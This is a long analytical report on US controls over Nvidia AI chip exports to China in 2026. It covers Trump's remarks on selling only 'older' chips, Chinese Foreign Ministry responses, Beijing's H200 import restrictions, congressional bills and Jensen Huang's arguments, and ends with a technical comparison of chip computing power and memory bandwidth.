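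Trump's attitude to the number of chips sold had changed. In October 2025 he called chip sales "good for us", and in December the government was to receive 25% of the proceeds. A year later he did not mind if none were sold. His tone had changed more than his policy, since he neither withdrew the licences nor publicly asked BIS to stop granting them. But companies hoping to sell more could no longer assume that he saw the revenue as a reason to approve the sales.

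### A ceiling that moves

Trump's limit of 20 November applied to present sales. In an interview with Fox News in Shenzhen, just before he flew home, he had said that he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell to China in "two years or three years", because Nvidia would have something better by then. ChinaTechNews pointed out in *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) that his term ends in January 2029. A two-year wait would end before then, but after three years the decision would fall to his successor.

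Trump came closest to defining "older" in passing, in the CNBC interview on 23 November. Eamon Javers had asked about Huang's possible criminal liability over export controls. Trump answered that Huang "sells chips that are older", and added, "I guess he was allowed to do the 200s and older." He said Huang would not be allowed to sell Blackwell and "various other things". His remarks accurately summarise the January rule and count the H200, but not Blackwell, as an older chip. But Trump was describing what Nvidia had been permitted to sell, and he gave no test for deciding whether a future chip would count as older.

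His remarks over the following week all concerned when Blackwell would cross the line:

- On 23 November, as RIA Novosti reported, he said that Blackwell would become obsolete in time and that he would not object to its sale then. China would have its own version by that point, he added.

- On 29 November a reporter asked whether China should have Blackwell. "No, not to Blackwell," Trump said, according to Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026). In the same conversation he said that Huang had two new chips coming "fairly soon" that would make Blackwell obsolete.

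- On 1 December, during a White House meeting with the president of Azerbaijan, he said that once the new chips arrived Blackwell would be "somewhat obsolete or older". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*, took this to mean that he was not against selling it to China at that stage. The Agence France-Presse report in The Korea Times' *Trump says Huang statement to Congress sounded 'very truthful'* (2026) adds that he played down calls for tougher controls on Blackwell and said that Huang would like to sell it there.

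Trump's remarks are consistent if "older" means older than whatever Nvidia currently sells at the top of its range, though headlines made them look like reversals, with Trump ruling Blackwell out one day and allowing it another. On this reading, Blackwell is off limits now and becomes acceptable later, without any change of principle. On 1 December he used "older" for a chip he had refused two days before, which is good evidence that he thinks of it this way.

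The timing is less consistent. "Two years or three years" is a long wait, while "fairly soon" could mean months. Strictly, "fairly soon" describes when the new chips will arrive, not when Blackwell could be sold, but if age is the only test, a chip becomes older when its successor arrives. As one precedent, Trump cleared the H200 for China about a year after its successor, Blackwell, had gone on sale in quantity. The same interval would allow Blackwell sales well before the end of his term.

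Trump's 20 November remark ties the limit to Nvidia's release schedule, so the chips that China may buy would get better with each new generation, even though "only older" sounds like a fixed restriction to American critics of the sales. Chinese buyers could eventually get Blackwell, but only after American companies have moved on to something faster. A regulator worried about military uses would normally look at what a chip can do, which does not change when a better one appears.

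The justification Trump gave on 23 November partly meets that objection. If China will have its own equivalent of Blackwell by the time the United States sells it the chip, the sale adds little to Chinese capabilities. But then the decision to sell should depend on what China can make, rather than on what Nvidia has released. Trump has treated these as the same test, although they could easily give different results. If Nvidia brought out a new generation every year while Chinese manufacturers fell further behind, for instance, an older Nvidia chip could still be better than anything China makes.

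The News International says Reuters reported that officials had not specified a technical threshold for "older". That attribution is doubtful because the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne contains no such passage. Trump named no threshold on 20 November, and in later remarks to CNBC he named products rather than a performance level. Exporters still had to follow the BIS rules, which do not use "older" as a test.

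## Beijing's position: Guo Jiakun's reply and the policy behind it

Trump spoke on a Friday, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry responded at its regular briefing the following Monday, 23 November. Chinese newspapers had published the response by 3:30 that afternoon, Beijing time, when the day had barely begun in the United States. Guo Jiakun therefore spoke before Trump's CNBC interview, Huang's reinstatement and the Megaspeed listing, which all came later on the same date.

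### The exchange of 23 November

A Reuters reporter asked Guo how China responded to Trump's statement that the United States wanted to sell it only older chips and was discussing this with the Chinese side. The reporter also asked whether China was discussing buying such chips with the United States. Guo's whole reply was, "On the United States' export control measures, China has already stated its position" (translated from the Chinese in Beijing Daily's *特朗普称只想向中国出售相对落后的芯片，外交部回应*, 2026).

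This answers the first question at most. Guo did not confirm or deny that the two sides were discussing purchases, and he did not refer the Reuters reporter to another ministry. He also shifted the subject slightly, from buying and selling, which depends partly on China, to export controls, which are entirely an American policy.

The first question also attributed to Trump a clearer claim than he had made. AsiaOne reported that he had mentioned a deal with China but had not said that chips were part of it. In the Chinese versions of Monday's question, Trump says that the two governments are in discussions "on this" (就此), meaning the sale of older chips. Either the reporter or the Chinese translation may have made the link more explicit. Guo did not dispute the premise, but that does not mean he confirmed it.

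Chinese newspapers also translated Trump's key word in two ways. Beijing Youth Daily's *特朗普称只想向中国出售较老的芯片，外交部回应* (2026) uses 较老的 ("older"). Beijing Daily uses 相对落后的 ("relatively backward"), the source of the phrase "less advanced" in some accounts of the exchange. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk dropped "relatively" from its headline and wrote of "backward chips".

Of the two translations, "older" describes when a chip came out, while "backward" describes its quality and suggests that the Americans are offering China inferior goods. Trump called the H200 "semi-obsolete" a few hours later, so the harsher word does not badly misrepresent his view. But he did not say "backward" on 20 November, and a Chinese reader who saw only Beijing Daily's version would have found the offer more insulting than an American who heard the original.

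### The position Guo was referring to

Guo did not say which earlier statement he meant. His ministry had explained its objections at some length on 12 and 17 November.

On 12 November a reporter asked Mao Ning, another spokesperson, about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University had obtained several H200s despite US export controls. Mao said she was not aware of the specific case. She said China firmly opposed the US overstretching the concept of national security, "setting up discriminatory lists of various kinds" and suppressing Chinese institutions without justification, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). The lists presumably include the Entity List and the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

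Guo gave a fuller statement on 17 November, the day after BIS filed its rule on overseas data centres. Phoenix TV, a Hong Kong broadcaster, had asked him about the new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026* (2026), he repeated the charge about national security and added that the United States was abusing export controls to interfere in trade between China and other countries and to "go after China's high-tech industry". He called this "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", said it harmed Chinese companies and disrupted supply chains, and promised that China would "do what is necessary" to protect its interests.

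"Long-arm jurisdiction" is the Chinese government's usual term for American laws that reach people and companies outside the United States. The term fairly describes the new rule, since BIS now claims authority over what data centres abroad may rent to Chinese companies. The US government answers that the chips depend on American technology and that it may attach conditions to their export. China's complaint about national security is more a matter of judgement, since AI chips have both civilian and military uses and the two governments disagree about how much weight to give the military ones.

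Guo also said that the rule ran "counter to the common understandings between the two countries". The Commerce Ministry was blunter the same day. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), its spokesperson threatened countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way", and said that the American measures departed from the "important consensus" the two heads of state had reached. The spokesperson also asked Washington to return to settling differences through consultation. Neither ministry identified any specific promise on chips that the United States had broken.

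Most of Guo's language was already in use. On 4 June, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yongqian was asked about American moves to close "regulatory loopholes" in chip controls. Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026) reports that she accused Washington of abusing export controls in the name of national security, harming Chinese companies and undermining the stability of semiconductor supply chains. Guo made the same three points in November.

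Beijing's position is a fairly general objection to restrictions. In the month's earlier briefings, which Guo referred to, China opposed American limits on chips, including, by implication, a policy of selling it only older ones. It did not say there whether it wanted to buy the H200, how many it would accept or on what terms.

### Long answers and short ones

Guo's answer on the 23rd looks abrupt beside his answer on the 17th, but it was the long answer that was unusual. He gave several short ones on chips that month:

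- On 9 November he said that China's position on American chip exports to it was consistent, and suggested that reporters ask the "competent authorities" about details, according to Yicai's *外交部回应美国输华芯片相关问题* (2026).

- On 11 November Reuters asked about American lawmakers who wanted tighter technology restrictions because of the Huang affair. Guo again said that the position was consistent, and ifeng's *美议员呼吁收紧美国的科技限制，外交部回应* (2026) records nothing more.

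- On 17 November, at the same briefing as the long answer, Agence France-Presse (AFP) asked about the Megaspeed investigation and whether any Chinese firms had obtained chips through the company. Guo said he had just answered a related question and that China's position was consistent.

- On 18 November AFP asked about Nvidia's announcement that it was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on November 18, 2026* has Guo replying that China had stated its "principled position" more than once.

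- On 24 November Bloomberg asked about Huang's return, and Guo had no comment. AFP asked about the Megaspeed listing. He said that China had made its position clear more than once and that he had "nothing further to add", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on November 24, 2026*.

Beijing may have kept its answer on the 23rd short to avoid a quarrel so soon after Xi and Trump had met. Newtalk's *川普稱只想賣給中國「落後晶片」 北京弱弱地回了「這一句」* (2026) takes this view. Its headline says Beijing replied "feebly", and the article says China was "clearly" avoiding a conflict over the chip trade, but it offers no evidence beyond the reply itself.

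The dates mostly count against the idea that Guo was holding back to keep relations calm. He had already given brief answers on 9, 11 and 18 November, before the leaders met on the 19th, and he made his harshest attack only two days before the meeting, when a wish for calm should have been strongest. The best evidence for restraint is his answer on the 24th. The United States had by then blacklisted seven companies, one of them reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, and Guo replied with two sentences and no threat, although a formal American measure had drawn a full condemnation a week earlier. But the listed companies were in South-East Asia, and AFP had brought up the alleged spy in its question, which gave him another reason to say little.

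A simpler explanation, which also fits more of the record, is that Guo's short reply was routine. He spoke at length when a broadcaster asked about a new US rule, but was brief when reporters asked about an investigation, a company's sales or a politician's remark. Trump's comment on "older chips" belonged with the latter because it changed no regulation. Guo also gave Reuters a long answer about the failed UN climate conference at the same briefing, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026*, so he was not simply being curt with the agency.

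A third possibility is that the two governments were discussing chip purchases and Guo wanted to keep the talks private. He didn't deny it, though he might have hesitated to contradict Trump in public even if Trump had overstated matters. His silence is very weak evidence that there were talks. Also on the 23rd, a reporter asked whether the leaders of China, Russia and the United States had discussed Ukraine at their joint meeting in Shenzhen. Guo replied that China had already released information about the meeting, and he restated China's position on the war. He evidently makes a habit of not describing high-level talks, so he would probably have avoided the question about chips whether or not anyone was negotiating.

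The Foreign Ministry may also have had little to say. Guo's advice on 9 November to ask the competent authorities suggests that other departments made the decisions about American chips. Their actions over the year are a better guide to Chinese policy than his remarks.

### What Beijing did about the H200

China began restricting the H200 in the same week that the United States eased its limits on exporting the chip there. BIS released its new licensing rule on Tuesday 13 January, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Apparently on the same day, Chinese officials called domestic technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy the chips "unless necessary". Customs authorities told customs agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter China. These details come from *China's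 customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Standard that cites unnamed people briefed on the instructions. One of them said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now", but thought this might change.

The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026), citing the American technology publication The Information, described the guidance as deliberately vague. Officials would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university research laboratories. If the November reports about Northwestern Polytechnical University were accurate, the buyer was of a kind that Beijing had been prepared to allow, and the obstacle came from the United States.

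The way the system worked suggests that Beijing had not settled on a policy, or wanted to be able to change it quietly. Because the instructions were vague, companies had to ask what counted as necessary, and officials could admit more chips later without repealing anything. Reuters reported at the time that Beijing's motives were unclear. MLex's *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026) connected the customs notice with a broader push for self-sufficiency, and noted that China had banned a set of foreign cybersecurity products at about the same time.

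Very little happened for the next six months. In February the Commerce Department reported no sales, and in April Lutnick said the same. Chinese state media presented the delay as a sign of strength. A March headline in the Global Times quoted an analyst saying Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional", and an April headline attributed the lack of sales to uncertainty about American policy and security concerns.

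The first deliveries became public on 14 July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He said there had been "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents" and called the quantity "trivial", Quaggin reported. His answer covered only licensed exports, not smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

Kessler's testimony is another reason to be cautious about the later report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. He was describing shipments to Hong Kong as well as to the mainland, so if the total was trivial in mid-July, nearly all of the 600,000 would have had to arrive in less than four months.

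By August, China had replaced its outright refusal of January with a licensing system, and that month it granted import licences for ByteDance and Tencent. A Chinese company now needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments to buy the chips.

Lutnick did not seem to think this had changed much. "The Chinese haven't really taken it up," he told reporters of the H200 offer at the start of September, after a G20 technology meeting in North Carolina, according to IANS's *China ignored US chip offer, says Lutnick* (2026). He said Beijing had raised concerns about the offer, which he called an "olive branch", and concluded that "we're just gonna let it go". When a reporter asked whether Trump might ease the controls further when he next met Xi, Lutnick said he did not think so, because the existing offer had not achieved its purpose.

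His remark fairly summarized the first seven months of the year, but it was already going out of date. Chinese companies were receiving chips by then, and the quarter in which Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of them had begun. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, those sales would come to 80,000 chips, only about 9% of the number BIS had cleared by May.

Neither government explained the rise. Beijing had refused almost all the chips through the spring, but by autumn it was rationing them. It may have decided that its largest companies needed more computing power than Chinese suppliers could provide, or it may have been testing how a limited import system would work. The narrow approvals are consistent with either explanation, since even large internet companies had received only a fraction of what their American licences allowed.

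### Why a government might object to controls and discourage purchases

In November China accused the United States of disrupting normal trade and harming Chinese companies, even though in January its own officials had told those companies not to buy a chip that Washington was willing to sell them.

The two policies are easier to reconcile if the main issue is who decides. China can hold that the United States has no right to restrict its access to chips, and also that it is entitled to restrict its own imports, as many governments would say about food or medicines. On this view the H200 offer, which Lutnick saw as an olive branch, was not much of a concession. It partly relaxed controls that Beijing considered illegitimate, and left the restrictions on Blackwell and chipmaking equipment, and the various lists, as they were. Accepting it eagerly might have weakened Beijing's case against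 the remaining controls.

A second reason is that the supply was unreliable. Huo Jianguo, a former president of a Chinese trade research academy, told the Global Times that the United States "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". The newspaper published his comment in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) on the afternoon of Guo's reply. His description fits the H20 reasonably well, but it fits the H200 less well because Nvidia stopped shipping that chip itself. The effect on Chinese customers was still much the same, and a company that had built its data centres around the H200 would have run short of chips within months of the first deliveries.

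Beijing's interests also differ from those of Chinese technology companies. A company training a model this year wants the best chip it can get, which is often the H200. The government wants companies to buy from domestic chipmakers, which need revenue and experience to improve. If every company chose for itself, those chipmakers might lose the orders, so officials have a reason to discourage purchases that make sense for each buyer. How well this works depends on what Chinese factories can produce.

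The same consideration may explain why Beijing did not keep the ban. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told the Global Times that Chinese processors could already handle much of the work of inference, or running finished models. Training is harder because many chips must work together reliably over fast connections, and a company that changes hardware must also adapt its software. Import licences for a few large developers would give them foreign chips for training, where domestic chips were weakest, and leave most of the inference market to Chinese suppliers. No official has described the policy this way, so this explanation is a guess, though it fits both the January guidance and the August licences.

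Bargaining may also have played a part. China wanted more than the H200, and a government that appears desperate for a product is in a poor position to ask for better terms. But Beijing began admitting chips in the summer without announcing that it had received anything in return, which weakens this explanation.

These reasons make the policy coherent, but not all of the rhetoric is accurate. The Foreign Ministry complains that American controls harm Chinese companies, but omits the harm China's own restrictions on the same chips did to those companies. Its complaint is stronger about data centres abroad, because the January restrictions applied only to chips entering China.

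This may also help explain why Guo was so much angrier on 17 November than on the 18th. The new rule threatened the rented computing power that Chinese companies relied on. Nvidia's halt ended a trade that Beijing had itself blocked for months and then kept small. Protesting loudly against the halt would have raised questions about the Chinese import licences and suggested that China badly needed the chips.

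Chen estimated that the H20 and H200 chips already in China could sustain companies' current operations for another six to 12 months from late November, or until some time between May and November 2027. He expected companies to have difficulty when they needed larger clusters to train their next flagship models.

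## The American alternatives: sell no AI chips, or sell more of them

In Washington, Trump has opponents on both sides. Members of both parties think China should not get chips that can train or run advanced AI, such as the H200, though they don't want to ban every processor. Jensen Huang thinks American companies should sell China as much as national security allows.

### Who wants to stop the sales

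John Moolenaar's statement in November that "our most advanced AI chips" were not for sale did not make clear whether he meant to include the H200, but he had objected when Trump approved that chip in December 2025. *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry* (Roy, 2025) reports that he opposed selling "cutting-edge chips" to Chinese companies and said it risked undercutting the "extraordinary strategic advantage" of Trump's first term. He asked the Commerce Department to brief him by 15 January, and BIS issued the licensing rule on 13 January.

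Republicans and Democrats in the Senate agree more firmly about smuggling than about licensed sales. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, told the hearing of 3 December, "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut." But according to the transcript published by Hendrix, he named smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as the routes in his opening statement. He did not mention the sales that his own party's administration had licensed. Elizabeth Warren attacked those sales and accused Huang and "his friends in the Trump administration" of making money by "selling out".

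Former officials of both parties had made the case to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January, the day after BIS issued its rule. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said he wanted to "dispel a few myths" that were leading policymakers toward "a losing path", according to *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. Jon Finer, who held a similar post under Biden, worried that the H200 would set a precedent for "even more advanced chips", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Finer's worry was reasonable, since ten months later Trump was telling interviewers when he might allow Blackwell.

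### The argument from scarcity

The case for stopping sales starts from the claim that Chinese AI developers lack computing power more than anything else. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that China has some of the world's best AI engineers but cannot make frontier chips "at the scale, yield, or sophistication its ambitions require". The committee blames this shortage for China's weaker models and its dependence on data centres abroad. Moolenaar told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that China lagged most clearly in total computing power (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2025). If chips are the main constraint, each American chip sold to China lets its engineers do work they otherwise could not.

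On this view, it matters little that the H200 is a generation old, because a developer that cannot buy the best chips can often connect a larger number of worse ones, though this takes more electricity and engineering. Huawei and DeepSeek have promoted that strategy, according to California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*. The same article cites calculations by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the strategy cannot close the gap with the United States because Chinese factories make too few chips. Imported H200s would make up the shortfall. By McGuire's account, the highest public estimate of Huawei's 2025 output was about 400,000 AI chips. By May 2026, Commerce had approved more than twice that number from Nvidia and AMD.

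The administration answers that few of those chips ever arrived, as Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July. Two days later FDD replied with a brief titled *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026).

Both can be right, because Kessler was counting chips for a whole country, while training a model takes only one company's cluster. Chen Jing, the Chinese analyst, told the Global Times that training takes "thousands or even tens of thousands of chips" working together for months. Several Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each by early November. That is a small share of China's computing power, but it falls within Chen's range for a training run. The low national total is therefore less reassuring than Kessler suggested.

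Trump gives a different answer. He says China now makes its own equivalent of the H200. If that is true and Chinese factories can make it in quantity, imports add much less.

### Civilian chips and military users

Opponents of the sales also doubt that BIS can keep the chips in civilian hands. Witnesses at the January hearing, who included Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass, said China's one-party rule would make it nearly impossible to stop privately bought chips from helping its armed forces. Although BIS can check who buys a chip, it has no way to make a Chinese company refuse its own government. The sales may also help the military indirectly, since a company that imports H200s for its chatbot leaves more Chinese-made chips for other buyers, including the armed forces.

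Huang did not really contest this when House investigators interviewed him on December 1. According to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a hostile summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, he said he was unfamiliar with military uses of Nvidia's technology, was not aware that the Chinese military used its chips, and would defer to the US government on such matters.

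He could better reply that a government that can commandeer chips will presumably supply its armed forces first, from whatever stock exists. Unless military demand is very large, a ban would mostly take computing power from shopping sites, chatbots and AI laboratories. The military argument would still have some force, but mainly because better Chinese AI in general would eventually help the armed forces too. It is not a good reason to expect a ban to leave Chinese weapons designers short of chips next year.

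### What Commerce approved

The opponents got their best new evidence on 19 November, the day before Trump's press conference, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the BIS licensing records. BIS had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Mast used a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows disclosure when secrecy would harm the national interest. His committee called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the law's history.

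The records cover only permissions granted up to 11 May. The total may have grown since then, as a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to get approval in July, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deliveries stayed far below the number approved, with Nvidia's licensed sales at perhaps 80,000 chips in the quarter to October.

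Even well-informed critics failed to distinguish approvals from deliveries. McGuire called it "astonishing" that companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies had received over 30% of the AI chips sent to China, but the records show their share of approvals, not deliveries. Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, notes that the Pentagon added some of these companies to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. McGuire's underlying question, whether Commerce had carried out a serious security review, does not depend on either point.

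Two other details bear on that question more directly:

- Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast described as suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had reported that they had empty offices and links to companies under US national security sanctions. The committee describes these as requests by Nvidia to rely on the two firms in its sales. Mast himself said "if BIS approved" the sales, so he had not established that it did.

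- Every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low", according to the committee. A rating that is the same for every customer tells a reviewer almost nothing.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, concluded that BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny".

Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo replied that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". BIS said that several agencies took part in these decisions and that Congress had also received information on denials. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, called shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market and pointed out that BIS had approved only about one chip in four.

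The ratio is weaker evidence of care than Rasgon suggested, because applicants can ask for more chips than they expect to get, and some of the other 2.5 million may have been awaiting a decision in May. Beijing's import restrictions kept deliveries small, so their size isn't evidence of American caution. However, Crosley (2026), in *The H200 Paradox*, a blog post for the data-centre company Introl, blames part of the delay on the State Department, saying it was holding up some 400,000 approved H200s in February.

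### The bills before Congress

In November 2026 the limit on what Nvidia could sell China was still set by a BIS regulation, which the administration could rewrite, as it had in January. The AI OVERWATCH Act would put a limit into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January, six days after the H200 rule took effect.

The bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for two years, according to Crosley. It would also let lawmakers block chip exports that Commerce had licensed, according to Forkast. The ban would not cover the H200, so it would put into law the limit Trump already sets. If the bill became law in December 2026, the ban would end in December 2028, about when Trump has said he might let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China. The ban would constrain him mainly if he meant to allow those sales sooner, as some of his remarks in late November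 suggested.

The power to block exports would matter more for the H200, since Congress could then stop a sale the president wanted. Supporters of trade with China could fairly object that this would make American supply even less predictable, because a Chinese buyer that already needs approval from Washington and Beijing would also have to worry about Congress.

The bill was still moving through Congress in July. On 1 December Moolenaar urged Congress to put "bipartisan export control legislation" into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, by the end of the month, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). He did not name the measures, but his appeal shows that they were not yet law, despite a lopsided committee vote more than ten months earlier.

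In December 2025, Huang met members of the Senate Banking Committee and pressed them to drop a provision that would have made sales to China harder (The National, 2025). Warren demanded at the time that he testify in public and under oath, which he did a year later.

### Huang's case for selling

Huang repeated his case on 1 December 2026 in a written statement to House investigators. He argued that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, and that the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the statement. It also includes his 2025 argument to investors that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese rivals win customers abroad and leaves the United States worse off.

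The argument depends on software as much as on chips. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's own software platform, and moving their work to another make of chip takes time and skilled engineers. While most of them use CUDA, a rival needs more than a good processor to attract them. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to do the work of switching. They then have less reason to return to Nvidia, and Huawei can offer the resulting software to customers in other countries.

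Chen Jing agrees with Huang about the mechanism. He told the Global Times that once customers can run their models reliably on other suppliers' chips, Nvidia's advantage from CUDA will weaken. The engineering point is sound, although the Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has an interest in telling Americans that their controls will backfire.

Moolenaar answered the software argument a year earlier, in a letter to Lutnick published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). He wrote that Americans who wanted to sell more chips to "lock in" Chinese use of American technology were accepting Huawei's claims too readily. The research firm TechInsights had found that critical components of Huawei's flagship chip came from factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Nvidia's absence helps Huawei only if Huawei has enough chips to sell, and Moolenaar doubted it could make them in China.

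Secretary of State Marco Rubio, one of the administration's China hawks, told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead. A ban on chips gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to build their own, but they may not be able to without the best machines.

Beijing may not allow the dependence Huang describes. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 in favour of domestic chips, according to Particle.news' *Congress Demands H200 Export Rationale*. He said this days after Trump had offered the chip, while the administration was defending the sales. Beijing's customs restrictions in January supported his claim. Huang can reply that Chinese officials later let some chips in, and that they would hardly have needed to restrain Chinese companies unless those companies wanted American chips.

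Another argument for selling is that revenue from China pays for the research that keeps Nvidia ahead. This was more persuasive when the company was smaller. In 2025 Huang complained that a Chinese AI market worth $50 billion was effectively closed to American industry. That is less than half of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Licensed Hopper sales to China made up 2% of that quarter's revenue. Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5%, according to Inquisitr, so Nvidia presumably sold them many other products that did not depend on the H200 licences. Nvidia is growing fast enough to fund its research without H200 sales to China. Losing Chinese developers could still hurt it later, but that is part of the software argument.

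### What Huang changed in December

Huang's position is closer to Trump's than the quarrel in Washington suggests. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. Selling China fewer chips, and only those Americans have already moved past, meets both conditions. The January rule took much the same approach. Huang differs from Trump over whether it matters if no chips go to China. He thinks that it is in America's national interest for the world to run its AI on American technology, and that a lack of Chinese orders works against this.

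Huang's views on smuggling changed more than his views on sales. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The House Foreign Affairs Committee said that when asked repeatedly on 1 December, he would not say whether he stood by that claim, but that he no longer denied smuggling occurred and called it a "complex problem". Moolenaar welcomed the change and said Huang had begun "moderating his opposition" to legislation against smuggling. Both accounts come from Huang's critics, but his own Senate statement supports the main point. In it he wrote that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling", and that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics.

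He also changed his emphasis. To the House on 1 December he argued openly against a total ban. Two days later, in the Senate statement, he mentioned "earnest policy debates" about China, left out the warning about Chinese competitors and said that Nvidia's job was to comply with whatever policy the government chose. He was probably being tactful before a hostile committee. He withdrew nothing, and his list began with the principle that the world should build its AI on American technology.

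### Disagreements about fact and about risk

Some of the dispute is about facts that the US government could largely establish. Commerce could publish how many chips it has licensed since May, how many crossed the border and what happened to the applications it did not approve. The record could also be used to check whether BIS reviewed the buyers properly, but most of it is confidential.

The larger factual questions are whether a ban would make Chinese chipmakers improve faster, and whether Chinese developers would stay on CUDA if they could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Huang predicts that both would happen, which requires Chinese industry to be within a fairly narrow range of strength. It has to be strong enough to build good substitutes if America stops selling, yet weak enough that customers still prefer Nvidia if America keeps selling. Moolenaar thinks it is weaker than that, so a ban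 would be effective. Trump sometimes talks as if it were stronger, in which case neither selling nor refusing would make much difference.

Better evidence about Huawei would narrow these differences but not end them, because the two sides also weigh the risks differently. Selling chips gives Chinese developers more computing power now in exchange for American influence over what they use later. People who expect the next few years of AI to decide the balance of military power will consider that a bad trade even if Huang is right about CUDA, while those who expect the competition to last decades may accept some Chinese gains now to keep Huawei from becoming the world's other supplier.

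Scott and Huang both told the Senate hearing that America had to win the AI race. Scott said the race was "not simply about market share". Huang's first principle is that the world's AI should run on American technology, so market share is a large part of what he means by winning.

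## What could count as an older chip

Trump said he wanted only older chips to go to China but gave no threshold. A chip's age is a poor guide to its computing power: Nvidia's H20 and H200 both reached customers in 2024, yet the H200 is more than six times as powerful. US export rules are based on a chip's capabilities, not its age. Whether "older" covers the H200, or will one day cover Blackwell, depends on where the capability threshold is set.

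### Computing power

BIS rates computing power by total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in its November threshold for overseas data centres. TPP multiplies operations by bit length to put different number formats on one scale, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long.

NVIDIA's specification sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H200. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a model, doubling the advertised speed. BIS counts the rate without the shortcut, which SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives as 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by eight gives a TPP of 15,832, which matches the figure in Cao's *Why Nvidia’s H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China’s Huawei*. Using the advertised 3,958 would give 31,664 and lead to the wrong conclusion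 that the H200 was too powerful for the January rule.

The same calculation gives 2,368 for the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 36,000 for the B200, a Blackwell chip that performs 4,500 trillion. Nvidia's later B300 reaches about 60,000 because Nvidia made it much faster at 4-bit arithmetic, and BIS uses whichever format gives the highest score.

TPP understates one advantage of the newer chips. The B200 can do 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, but 9,000 times four is still 36,000, so the extra speed doesn't raise its score. A developer whose model works well with 4-bit numbers can get up to twice as much computing out of the chip. The H200 has no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, so for that developer the B200's speed advantage grows from 2.3 times to about 4.5 times.

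### Why memory counts separately

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that moves between a chip and its memory each second. It often matters more than TPP for running a trained model, because a GPU sits idle until its data arrives.

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, the chip has to read all of it. The H200's memory delivers 4.8 terabytes per second, so the user gets at most about 69 tokens a second. The H200 could do the arithmetic, about two operations per weight, for 14,000 tokens a second, so it spends more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

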